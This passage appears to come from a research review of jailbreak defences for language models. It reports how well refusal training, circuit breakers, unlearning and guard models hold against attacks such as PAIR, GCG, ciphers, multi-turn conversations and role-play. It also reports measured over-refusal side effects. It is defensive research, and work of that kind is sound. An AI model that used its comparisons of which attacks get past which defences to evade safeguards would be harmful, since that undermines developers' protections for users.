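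Refusal training transferred poorly, and Zhang and colleagues have a plausible explanation. The training taught the model to decline questions in the form it saw them, but harmful answers remained just as likely once a jailbreak got past the refusal. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability and equals 1 when it predicts every word with certainty. Llama's perplexity on harmful answers was 1.7 both before the defence and after refusal training, but 1.8 million after circuit breakers.

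Another comparison within the study supports this. The researchers ran direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, at two settings. The setting that reduced the probability of harmful answers more also protected the model much better. On Llama, human-written jailbreaks succeeded 24% of the time with the weaker setting and 0.2% with the stronger one. But over-refusal rose from 9% to 36%, an increase that circuit breakers mostly avoided.

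PAIR was the main attack that still had some success. Even against the better unlearning methods, it succeeded 14% to 26% of the time across the two models, excluding circuit breakers on Llama. Many of these successes involved open-ended requests, such as for an essay promoting a prejudice. The material for such an essay is spread widely through what a model knows, so unlearning has no compact set of facts to remove. The weakness was larger before the defence, when PAIR succeeded on at least 73% of the new questions.

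### Recombining known tactics

If attackers mostly build new jailbreaks from old tactics, training a model on enough of those tactics might protect it against combinations that nobody has tried yet. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) found about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics in real conversations between users and chatbots, and grouped them into 5,700 distinct kinds. The average jailbreak used six tactics. The researchers then had language models combine two to seven tactics at a time to write prompts for a training set called WildJailbreak, which pairs harmful prompts with refusals, and harmless prompts in the same styles with helpful answers.

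They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on different parts of this set. Without any safety training, the model answered 59% of direct harmful requests and 71% of the combined jailbreaks. After training on direct requests alone, it answered only 2% of direct requests but still answered 58% of the jailbreaks. After training on jailbreaks alone, it answered 3% of the jailbreaks and 21% of direct requests.

The protection therefore spread in both directions, but unequally. On the log scale introduced earlier, direct-request training had a side effect of −0.3 on jailbreaks, while jailbreak training had a side effect of −1.5 on direct requests. A developer who measured only the second effect might greatly overestimate how much ordinary refusal training protects against jailbreaks.

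The combined jailbreaks used for testing came from the same process as those in the training data, so they are a poor test of defence against unfamiliar attacks. A separate collection of human-written templates is a better one. Those templates succeeded 66% of the time without safety training and 14% after training on all of WildJailbreak. They succeeded 27% of the time against another model, even though it was trained on older public safety data that included templates from the same collection. Training on a wide range of tactics may therefore protect better than training on examples of the target attack, although the two training sets also differed in size and quality.

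The harmless examples reduced over-refusal and also appeared to improve protection against the outside templates. When Jiang and colleagues trained on harmful jailbreaks without the harmless lookalikes, the model refused 55% of harmless prompts written in a jailbreak style, apparently because it had learned to recognise the style. The outside templates still succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 16% when the training included the lookalikes. A model that sees the same disguises on harmful and harmless requests can't use the disguise to tell them apart, and what it learns instead may work better against other jailbreaks. However, adding the lookalikes also enlarged the training set, so the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

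Training on plain harmful requests protected against other jailbreaks to very different degrees in these three studies. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, it cut the success of other jailbreaks by about a fifth. In Zhang and colleagues' study, refusal training cut the success of human-written jailbreaks by a fifth on Llama but by nearly two-thirds on Mistral. With AttentionSwitch, the reduction was 87%. The models and prompts also differed, but comparisons within Zhang and colleagues' study, which used the same examples throughout, suggest that the method matters a great deal.

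### Why protection might carry over

One possible reason for such broad transfer is that many jailbreaks weaken the same internal signal. Suppose a model refuses when its activations represent a request as sufficiently harmful. Role-play, adversarial suffixes and rewording could all weaken that signal, and a defence that strengthened it would then help against all of them.

Researchers often describe such a signal as a direction. One can treat a model's activations at any moment as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Moving the point one way might make a refusal more likely, and moving it the opposite way might make a refusal less likely. Several of the defences that Obidov and colleagues review push activations along a direction associated with refusal or safety.

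If refusal depends on a single shared signal, one patch could block several kinds of jailbreak, miss others and make the model refuse harmless requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain harmful request produces a signal of 10 and the model refuses anything above 6. Role-play lowers the signal by 5, a suffix by 6 and a cipher by 9, so all three succeed. A patch that adds 3 to every signal raises role-play to 8 and the suffix to 7, so the model now refuses both. The cipher reaches only 4 and still works. A harmless question that mentions poison might rise from 4 to 7, and the model would wrongly refuse it.

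Some evidence suggests that the models already had most of what they needed to refuse, and that the jailbreaks kept them from using it. AttentionSwitch works against several types of attack, even though it only makes existing outputs stronger or weaker and its training examples use the kind of refusals the model already gives.

Xu and colleagues found that successful prompts from different attacks formed separate clusters in the activations of an early layer. In a deep layer, harmless prompts sat close together and the jailbreaks lay in a different region, a difference that a guard reading these activations could exploit. Hidden State Guard, one such defence, removed at least 96% of the successes of 11 out of 13 attacks on both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. It was less effective against a multi-turn attack (46% removed on Llama and 32% on Mistral) and translation into other languages (49% and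 20%). These figures are less direct evidence of transfer than the one-family experiments, because the guard's training data may have covered some of the same kinds of attack.

Jailbreaks are often long and strangely written, so the separation might show only that a model represents them differently from ordinary questions, not that it represents them as harmful. The undefended models answered many of these prompts despite the separation, so a guard may be able to use information in the activations that the model's own refusals do not depend on.

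Similar reasoning applies to attacks that work on more than one model. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 33 jailbreak strategies on 20 open models. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents harmless text by comparing which of 10,000 prompts each model places close together. The more alike two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No very similar pair showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

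From this, Angell and colleagues infer that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, in addition to any gaps in safety training's coverage of unusual inputs. If so, a defence that repairs the representation might stop many jailbreaks at once. But they studied whether a jailbreak transfers between models, not whether one patch affects several jailbreaks. Two similar models could share a dozen unrelated flaws that each need a separate repair. They also deliberately measured similarity on harmless prompts, so their measure doesn't show whether the models share a refusal signal.

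The effect of unlearning could spread through similarities between harmful answers, without a common refusal signal. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations for harmful answers cluster together, apart from those for harmless ones, even when the answers concern unrelated crimes. The answers also often share steps and opening phrases. Making a model less likely to explain theft could therefore make it less likely to explain bomb-making. This would account for protection on new questions and against any jailbreak that seeks the same kind of answer.

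Filters, too, may generalise more easily across attacks that share an aim. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector on a related problem, detecting attempts to make a chatbot reveal its developer's hidden instructions. The researchers left each of four attack families out of the training data in turn. On average, the detector caught 99.98% of the attacks from the missing family, with no false alarms. However, all four families had the same aim, while people use jailbreaks to ask for almost anything.

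### Where the protection stops

*HarmBench* (2024) gave early evidence that defending against one kind of jailbreak partly protects against others. Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and found that every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. They also trained a model specifically against GCG suffixes. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts that GCG keeps improving as the model changes. Each training step makes the harmful answer less likely and a fixed refusal more likely.

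GCG succeeded against the model trained with R2D2 only 5.9% of the time, compared with about 30% for Llama 2 13B. The fairest comparison is with Zephyr 7B, which had much the same training but without R2D2. Every attack in the study succeeded less often against the R2D2 model than against Zephyr. The reduction was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR, and the researchers concluded that a defence might need to include training on several different kinds of attack.

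In 2026, Obidov and colleagues found the same pattern with a newer defence. After they trained models on GCG suffixes alone, PAIR's success rate was 85% lower than against the undefended models, but PAIR was still the most successful of the four attacks in the table above.

Defences that stop most single-prompt attacks can still fail in longer conversations. By 2024, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training both looked strong against single-prompt attacks. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations during training and teaches it to behave safely anyway. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues found that experienced people conversing with the defended models succeeded on 52% of harmful requests against circuit breakers and 75% against latent adversarial training. Six automated single-prompt attacks together succeeded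 on 8% and 10%.

The comparison is between two kinds of attack on the same defended models, so it can't show whether the defence made conversational attacks more or less effective. The human testers also had up to half an hour per attempt and could adapt as they went, so the gap reflects their skill as well as the number of turns.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) provides the missing baseline for circuit breakers by testing an automated multi-turn attack on Llama 3 8B with and without them. The attack succeeded against the defended model 54% of the time, compared with an average of 3.8% for unfamiliar single-prompt attacks in the 2024 tests of circuit breakers. But it succeeded only slightly more often against the original model, so the multi-turn weakness existed before circuit breakers were added, and they slightly reduced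 it. The study used just ten harmful requests, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

Xu and colleagues' 2026 tests cover more attacks. They measured the share of each attack's successes that circuit breakers removed:

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutated templates | 87% | 97% |
| PAIR | 76% | 47% |
| Translation into other languages | 78% | 86% |
| Cipher | 100% | 60% |
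| Request disguised as computer code | 29% | 80% |
| Multi-turn conversation | 24% | 63% |

Circuit breakers reduced the success of all 13 attacks on both models by at least 23%, so they made neither model more vulnerable to any of these attacks. The multi-turn attack on Llama was among the least affected and would still have worked on roughly half of requests, which agrees with the 2025 result.

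Circuit breakers also worked differently on the two models. On Llama, they stopped every cipher attack but fewer than a third of the attacks disguised as code. On Mistral, they did better against code than against ciphers. Both attacks disguise text, so protection against one attack may not extend to others in the same family. A developer who tested only ciphers on Llama would have greatly overestimated the protection against disguised text. A defence's side effects may also differ from one model to another. Wang and colleagues similarly found that the side effects of resistance in bacteria often varied between species.

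A single shared refusal signal can't easily explain this difference between the two models. It could make one attack harder to stop than another, but the order should then be roughly the same in both models. The attacks may depend on several mechanisms that overlap to different degrees in different models. Long conversations may add another difficulty, which Xu and colleagues raise. Safety training uses mostly short exchanges, so a long dialogue can take a model into situations that the training barely covered.

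One result in Zhang and colleagues' study doesn't fit the usual pattern of partial protection. On the 100 questions that Llama had seen in training, GCG succeeded 55% of the time without a defence and 72% after refusal training. The undefended model was trained on the same harmless conversations, so the rise is not just an effect of further training. If it is reliable, this 17-point rise would mean that refusal training weakened the model against GCG. But on new questions GCG's success fell from 73% to 68%, and a few sizeable rises could occur by chance among the study's 144 comparisons of this kind.

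## Can a defence make a model weaker against something else?

Few researchers have tested whether a patch makes a model weaker against other attacks by running those attacks before and after the patch. Researchers know more about defences that raise other risks, such as leaking private data, but that is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. If other attacks do succeed more often after a patch, the cause may be fine-tuning in general, because fine-tuning a model on almost anything can slightly weaken its refusals.

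### Defences facing an unfamiliar attack

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, took five defences that researchers had mostly developed against machine-optimised attacks and tried them on jailbreaks in ordinary, fluent language, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. They ran 100 prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, with and without each defence. Four of the models refused every prompt without any defence. These are the attack success rates for the other two:

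| Defence | What it does | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | Swaps random characters | 38% | 49% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides some words and has the model fill them in | 36% | 28% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewrites the prompt | 32% | 62.5% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and checks what is left | 20% | 43% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks improbable text | 11% | 52% |

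In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, the attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it. The largest rise was 14 percentage points, for SmoothLLM on Phi-4. SmoothLLM makes ten copies of a prompt, alters a tenth of the characters in each, and follows the majority of the ten responses. The changes can break a fragile suffix, but they barely affect a story that the model can still follow. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the added noise can weaken a model that was only just refusing.

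However, the defences can't have caused some of the rises. The perplexity filter flagged no prompts in the whole study, so Phi-4 was effectively undefended in that test. Yet the attacks succeeded 11% of the time instead of 24%. Something else must have caused the gap, perhaps randomness in the model's answers or errors by the classifier that judged them. Erase-and-Check, as Pratap and colleagues describe it, also only blocks prompts, so it can't have raised the success rate of attacks on DeepSeek-R1 from 0% to 11%. Five of the 11 rises occurred with these two filters.

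The other six rises came from the three defences that change the prompt, which could induce a weakness. All three raised the success rate on Phi-4. This is some evidence that they weaken the model, but all three comparisons use the same undefended run, and if its result happened to be low, all three defences would look harmful. If the success rate on Phi-4 can be 24% in one run and 11% in another without any effective defence, a 14-point rise isn't much larger than the variation between runs. On Granite, Semantic Smoothing raised the success rate, while Self-Denoised Smoothing halved it.

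The study also lists a 29-point rise for a sixth defence, a monitor that watches whole conversations. But the researchers tested the monitor on multi-turn attacks and the undefended models on single prompts. They point out that the two figures aren't comparable, and the rise may just reflect the difference in attacks.

A much larger test found little sign that a defence created new weaknesses. The defence in *AlcaTRAz* inserts punctuation into the prompt at positions an algorithm chose to disrupt jailbreaks. The researchers tested it on 33 open models, using 22 attacks and plain harmful requests. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (a refusal) to 10 (full compliance), and the median score fell in 21 of these 23 conditions. In rare cases a model refused the original prompt but answered the altered one. The researchers don't report how many such cases there were or which attacks they involved,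 and they did not test adaptive attacks.

Goal Prioritization, one of the defences used for comparison, adds an instruction that tells the model to put safety before helpfulness. The share of answers scoring 0 to 2, the least harmful, rose from 6% to 32%, but the share scoring 8 to 10, the most harmful, also rose, from 50% to 55%. The average score fell from 6.7 to 6.0, so it doesn't reflect the increase in very harmful answers. These figures combine all the attacks, so they can't show whether the instruction made any one family of attacks more effective.

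Only three other studies make it possible to check whether a defence made individual attacks more successful. In Xu and colleagues' tests of circuit breakers and *HarmBench*'s test of R2D2, no attack's success rate rose. Zhang and colleagues found a rise for GCG, but it did not recur on new questions. None of these three studies or the two above establishes that a patch against one jailbreak family made another family more effective. If this effect exists, it isn't common enough to appear clearly in every test.

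A defence can have serious side effects without making the model more vulnerable to other attacks. *ASGuard* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5 against one kind of reworded request cut that attack's success rate to zero but raised the model's over-refusal rate to 98.5%. Similar training lowered Gemma 2's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 72.2 to 43.1.

### When one risk falls and another rises

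The evidence for side effects is stronger when researchers look beyond jailbreaks. Meng and colleagues call their method CrossRiskEval. Its risk vector has nine entries, three each for safety, fairness and privacy:

- The safety entries are toxic language, compliance with requests for help with illegal acts, and over-refusal.
- The fairness entries measure how badly a model recognises stereotypes, how often it agrees with them, and how often it answers questions that assume them.
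- The privacy entries measure how far a model's judgements about privacy differ from people's, how often it complies with direct requests for sensitive information, and how often it reveals real email addresses when a tester tries to extract them.

Meng and colleagues tested 32 defended models. They made 18 by applying six defences to each of three base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and used 14 that other researchers had trained and released. For each risk, they ran the original and the defended model five times with matching random seeds, then used a paired t-test to decide whether the change was significant. They excluded 26 comparisons in which the risk started near zero and barely moved, because even a tiny change from such a low starting point can be a large percentage change.

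That left 166 comparisons, each pairing a defence with a risk it did not target. The risk changed significantly in 128 of them (77.1%), rising in 83 and falling in 45.

Most of the imbalance comes from models released by other researchers, in which other risks rose 41 times and fell eight times. Among the 18 that Meng and colleagues trained, other risks rose 42 times and fell 37 times. The released models differ in their base models and training, so we can't tell from this study why they did worse. In the 18 models trained for the study, the safety defences, which are closest to jailbreak patches, lowered other risks 17 times and raised them nine times.

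Even a small change could count as statistically significant, because the five runs used the same prompts and varied only the random choices a model makes as it writes. On Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the success rate of attempts to extract email addresses rose from 42.9% to 44.6% after a safety defence, and this counted as a conflict. The runs also can't show whether training the same defence again would produce the same side effect.

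Other changes were far too big to dismiss this way, and they depended on both the method and the model. Safe Unlearning, which protected models against several kinds of jailbreak in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, raised Gemma 2 2B's compliance with direct requests for sensitive information from 2% to 31%, while DPO, another safety defence, slightly lowered it. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a method for making a model unlearn private data, raised Llama 3.2 1B's compliance with requests for help with illegal acts from 37% to 50%, but lowered compliance on the other two base models.

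Like collateral sensitivity, the effects were often one-way:

| Target of the defence | Other risk | Significant rises | Significant falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Privacy | 14 | 2 |
| Privacy | Fairness | 5 | 6 |
| Fairness | Safety | 8 | 6 |
| Safety | Fairness | 2 | 8 |

Fairness defences usually made privacy worse, but privacy defences were about as likely to improve fairness as to harm it.

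Some increases in vulnerability appeared only under a demanding test. Both the original Mistral 7B and a released version defended with Safe Unlearning refused every direct request for sensitive information. But attempts to extract real email addresses succeeded 54% of the time against the defended version, compared with 34% against the original. A developer who checks a jailbreak patch only with plain harmful requests could miss a similar increase.

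### Was it the defence or the extra training?

Meng and colleagues tested whether extra training alone could explain the rise in another risk in four cases. They trained on school-level maths problems, matching the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and general method of updating the weights. The table shows the relative change in the other risk.

| Base model and defence | Other risk | After the defence | After maths training |
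|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, NPO (privacy) | Helping with illegal acts | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Unbias (fairness) | Judgements about privacy | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Unbias (fairness) | Judgements about privacy | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Task Vector (fairness) | Helping with illegal acts | +56.3% | +19.9% |

Training on harmless maths problems lowered the other risk in two cases and raised it in the other two, by about a third as much as the defence did. Extra training could therefore explain part of the side effect in half of the cases, but not all of it in any. The control is imperfect because maths problems differ from a defence's training data in subject and style as well as purpose. A stricter control would use text about the same sensitive subjects without trying to change how the model responds to them.

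None of the nine risks is a type of jailbreak, so these results don't show that defending a model against role-play attacks can make it more vulnerable to cipher attacks. The toxicity test is the most relevant because its prompts are jailbreaks, but it measures how toxic the answers are and doesn't separate the attacks by type.

### Neurons shared by two risks

Meng and colleagues also looked inside the models for a possible cause. They studied five cases in which another risk had risen and two in which it had fallen. They focused on neurons in the feed-forward layers, the parts of a language model that process each word's representation separately. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, which influences what the model writes next.

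For each risk, the researchers picked a word that signals it, such as "Sure" at the start of an answer to a harmful request. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the probability of that word and kept the most influential ones, between 0.3% and 2.2% of the total. They then slightly raised and lowered the activation of each neuron that they had kept for both the targeted risk and the other risk. If the same change made one risk's word more likely and the other's less likely, they called the neuron conflict-entangled. They found between 30 and 185 of these neurons in each case.

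A defence that lowers its target risk by changing such a neuron could raise the other risk as a by-product. To test this, the researchers ran the defended model but set the conflict-entangled neurons back to the activations they had in the original model. They then calculated how much of the rise this had undone:

share undone = (defended − restored) / (defended − original)

Each term is the probability of the word that signals the other risk. In one case, a fairness defence had raised the probability of a word signalling a privacy risk from 14% to 55%. Restoring 52 conflict-entangled neurons lowered it to 43%, which undid 30% of the rise. Across the five cases where a defence had raised another risk, restoring these neurons undid between 22% and 95% of the rise. Restoring equal numbers of similar neurons from the same layers, chosen at random from those not linked to the risks, undid less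 than 4% on average in every case. The conflict-entangled neurons therefore seem to contribute to the side effect, although the probability of one word is a narrow measure of a model's behaviour.

The researchers then tried to prevent the side effect with Conflict-Aware Freezing, which trains the defence as usual but keeps the weights attached to the conflict-entangled neurons fixed. In the five cases, it offset between 35% and 196% of the rise in the other risk, and each defence still met its original target. With NPO on Llama 3.2 1B, for example, compliance with requests for help with illegal acts rose from 37% to 42% instead of to 50%.

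The 196% comes from a case on Gemma 2 2B in which the other risk ended up lower than before the defence, so freezing must have done more than cancel the side effect. In another case, freezing offset 100% of the rise, but the rise was only from 59.0% to 59.9%. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show whether the choice of neurons matters or whether any restriction on training would have helped. A developer could in principle use the same procedure on two jailbreak families to look for neurons that help against one and hurt against the other.

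### A hardened model that did worse

Evidence from a single model comes closer to showing that a defence can weaken a model against something else. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) tested a model hardened against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in the material a model reads. An attack on AI agents succeeded 39.2% of the time against this model, but only 11.5% of the time against its base model.

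That is more than a threefold difference, but it doesn't establish that the hardening caused the weakness. The difference could also come from the choice of training examples, the amount of extra training or chance. To isolate the effect of the hardening, researchers would have to harden several base models in the same way and compare each with a version that received the same amount of unrelated training. Nellessen and Kachman also ran the hardened model without the separate channel for untrusted text that its defence relies on, so they tested only part of the defence. They argue that many real deployments would also omit the channel, and they call for broader validation.

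*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) reports another apparent trade-off, in Llama 2 7B, though it could easily be chance. The study tested an attack that suppresses refusals by changing the model's activations, which requires access to the model itself. Under this attack, the standard model still refused 20.4% of 520 harmful requests and a version with latent adversarial training refused 16.9%, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. A related method, which disturbs the numerical form of the input words instead of the model's later activations, raised the refusal rate to 38.1%. So two closely related defences can have very different effects on the same model's resistance to the same attack.

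### How much ordinary fine-tuning can explain

Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, measured the rival explanation directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six sets of questions and answers, none of them meant as a defence, and then attacked each version with three automated methods, allowing up to five tries. These are the average success rates:

| Fine-tuning data | Average attack success | Change in percentage points |
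|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | |
| General harmless instructions | 20.4% | +1.6 |
| Electrical engineering | 20.0% | +1.2 |
| Law | 21.7% | +2.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% | +2.9 |
| Harmful requests with harmful answers, first set | 42.5% | +23.7 |
| Harmful requests with harmful answers, second set | 61.7% | +42.9 |

Every set increased the average, but the harmless and professional sets increased it only slightly. Judging by the percentages, each attack was tested with about 80 requests, so a change of 1.2 points for one attack corresponds to a single answer. The models' scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, even after training on harmful answers, so a developer who checked only those scores would have seen nothing wrong.

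The changes also varied by type of request, which the small averages don't show. After training on legal questions, GCG's success rate rose from 9.5% to 23.8% on requests for copyrighted material, a difference of three more answers, and fell from 37.5% to 31.3% on cybercrime requests, a difference of one fewer. A developer comparing a model's vulnerabilities before and after training could easily see some rise and others fall, even if the training had nothing to do with jailbreaks.

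Guard models can shift too, sometimes by more. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that fine-tuning WildGuard, a guard model, on Alpaca, the same harmless instructions that Pandey and colleagues used, made attacks more successful in 14 of 22 categories of harm. The success rate for malware and hacking rose by 30 percentage points. These are categories of request rather than families of jailbreak, but they show that a large, localised rise after a patch isn't enough evidence that the patch's content caused it.

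The hardened model in Nellessen and Kachman's test started from the same version of Llama that Pandey and colleagues used. Its 28-point gap is about ten times the largest average change that harmless or professional data produced, so ordinary drift seems unlikely to explain all of it. But the two studies used different attacks, and the hardening may have involved much more training. Pandey and colleagues' harmful datasets did cause changes of that size, but they taught the model to comply. Safety patches usually pair harmful requests with refusals, and none of the six datasets includes that combination.

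## Why might closing one gap open another?

Researchers have little direct evidence that patching a model against one family of jailbreaks makes another family more effective, but they have explanations of how it could happen. The most precise ones come from work on image classifiers, which are models that sort pictures into categories. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered so that the classifier gets it wrong. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates such pictures during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly.

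### Ignoring changes that matter

A few altered pixels can make a classifier misread a handwritten 3 that people still see as a 3. Adversarial training teaches the classifier to give the same answer despite such changes. But altering a few pixels can also turn the 3 into a 5, and then the classifier should change its answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that classifiers trained to withstand small changes were more likely than undefended ones to miss changes that should alter the answer.

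Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the two errors using f(x), the classifier's answer to an image x, and O(x), the answer people would give. They take an image x that the classifier gets right and consider altered versions, x*, that differ from it by at most a set amount, ε.

- In a sensitivity example, f(x*) ≠ f(x) but O(x*) = O(x). The classifier changes its answer when it shouldn't.
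- In an invariance example, f(x*) = f(x) but O(x*) ≠ O(x), and people still recognise a digit in x*. The classifier keeps its answer when it should change it.

The argument depends on how one measures the size of a change. Suppose the smallest change that turns an image x into a different digit has size ε*. By simple measures, such as the number of altered pixels, some harmless changes are larger than that. A classifier trained to ignore only changes smaller than ε* may still fail on these larger harmless ones, but if the limit is set above ε*, the classifier will also ignore the change that made a new digit. A measure that always matched human judgement would solve the problem, but finding one is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could classify an image perfectly by looking up the nearest labelled example.

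The same thing can happen with text. A hypothetical filter measures change by counting the words that differ, and it correctly blocks a certain harmful request. A jailbreak changes six words of that request but keeps its harmful aim, while a harmless question differs from the request by only three words. If the developer trains the filter to ignore changes of up to two words, the jailbreak may get through. With a limit of six, the filter blocks both the jailbreak and the harmless question. With a limit of three, four or five, it blocks the harmless question and may still let the jailbreak through.

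In that example, a higher limit causes over-refusal. It can also cause the filter to allow harmful requests. If the filter allows a harmless question and a harmful request differs from it by only three words, a filter that ignores up to six changed words will allow the harmful request too. This is an induced weakness if the filter blocked that request before the training.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument by altering test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and asking 40 people to label them. A method that alters as few pixels as possible changed what people saw in 55 of 100 images. On the images that now showed a different digit, an undefended classifier agreed with people 80% of the time, and five defended ones agreed 27% to 58% of the time. When the method could instead change every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the undefended classifier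 agreed with people 51% of the time and the defended ones 8% to 27%. Some of these images were altered more than a particular defence was designed to handle, so not every failure contradicts its designers' claims.

One of the defences came with a proof that it would keep the correct label on at least 87% of test images, whatever anyone did to the pixels within the 0.4 limit. It agreed with people on 63% of 100 automatically altered images, but on only 12% of 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is still right even after the image has become a different digit.

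Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same pattern in their MNIST classifier. Adversarial training raised its accuracy on sensitivity examples from 0% to 88.9% but lowered it on invariance examples from 80.0% to 57.9%.

Some evidence comes from text too. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that predate today's chatbots, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They attacked the models either by swapping in synonyms, which should not change the answer, or by replacing one word with its opposite, which usually should. A defence against synonym attacks cut their success rate on BERT from 37% to 11%, but the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 57% to 63%. On RoBERTa, the antonym rate rose from 56% to 67%.

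This mechanism predicts an induced weakness, and researchers have measured one in image classifiers and small text classifiers. None of these experiments involved a model deciding whether to refuse, so applying the result to jailbreaks is an inference. It is less of a stretch for guard models, which are themselves text classifiers. Jailbreak defences also train models mainly on harmful requests, which teaches them to keep refusing when the wording changes. Over-refusal, as in the first half of the invented example, is therefore a more likely side effect than a new weakness.

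### Attacks that call for different defences

A model may also be unable to withstand two kinds of attack at once if each one destroys the evidence that the model needs to withstand the other. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that this can happen, using a simple artificial dataset. Each item belongs to a class y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and has d + 1 features:

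- x₀ equals y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise.
- x₁ to x_d each come from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is a small number proportional to 1/√d.

The feature x₀ is informative about the class by itself. Each of the other features is almost uninformative alone, but their sum predicts the class well.

One attacker may change every feature slightly, by up to 2η. Another may change features by any amounts that total no more than 2. Let p₀ be 95%, d be 10,000 and η be 0.02. For items in class +1, the sum of the weak features averages 200, with a standard deviation of 100. The attacker who makes many small changes can take 0.04 off each feature, which lowers the sum by 400 and usually makes it negative. The attacker with a total budget of 2 can lower the sum by only 2, but can use the whole budget to turn x₀ from +1 into −1. These are the accuracies that follow:

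| Evidence the classifier uses | No attack | Small change to every feature | Changes totalling 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ alone | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier, however it combines the features, can average more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks on this data. A classifier that always answers +1 reaches 50%. They prove almost the same result for the case where one attack makes small changes to every feature and the other moves the features around, much as rotating or shifting an image does.

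The effect is less extreme on real images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the researchers trained one model against small changes to every pixel and another against changes with a limited total. Against the kind of attack it was trained on, the first model scored 71.0% and the second 66.2%. A single model that matched both could have scored up to 66.2% against an attacker who picks the more damaging attack for each image, but the best single model scored 61.1%.

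That five-point shortfall is a limit on how well one model can resist both attacks, and it doesn't mean that defending against one made the other more effective. The undefended model scored 0% under either attack. Training only against changes with a limited total raised accuracy under small changes to every pixel to 53.4%, so the defence gave substantial protection against the other attack, though a gap remained. A defence would create a new weakness only if it taught the model to drop evidence it had previously relied on. In the artificial dataset, this would happen if a developer began with the sum of the weak features and switched to x₀. Tramèr and Boneh also cite earlier experiments on images in which strengthening a model against one kind of change weakened it against another.

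Later work has narrowed the shortfall. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) introduced a way to generate training examples by choosing, at each step, the kind of change that does the most damage. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, added a penalty for giving different answers to the same image under two strong attacks. With a small network, their method withstood three kinds of attack on 44.6% of CIFAR-10 images, hardly better than the 43.9% of the 2019 method. With a much larger network, it withstood all three on 53.3% of images and the hardest one on 54.7%, so nearly every image that survived the hardest attack also survived the other two. *S2O* (2026) combined RAMP with another training method and reported the best results so far in two settings. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) extends the approach to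 defences with guarantees.

All of these results are for image classifiers. Prompts have no obvious equivalent of a small change to every pixel, and nobody has proved a similar limit for jailbreak families. The closest finding in language models is probably from Meng and colleagues, who identified neurons with opposite effects on two risks. A shared refusal signal would have the opposite result, since strengthening it should help against several families.

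### Learning what attacks look like

A model in training learns whatever distinguishes the attacks it sees from the harmless requests, which may not be what the developer intended. If every attack in the training data shares a superficial feature that no harmless example has, the model can get every example right by refusing whenever the feature appears. Researchers call this a shortcut. Attacks without the feature would still get through, and the model would refuse harmless requests that have it.

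Shortcuts fit into an older account of why jailbreaks work. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) propose two causes. The first is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a wide range of text and its refusals from a much narrower set of examples, so it can understand and answer some kinds of input that its safety training never covered. The second is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a jailbreak can make these aims conflict so that refusing becomes less likely than complying.

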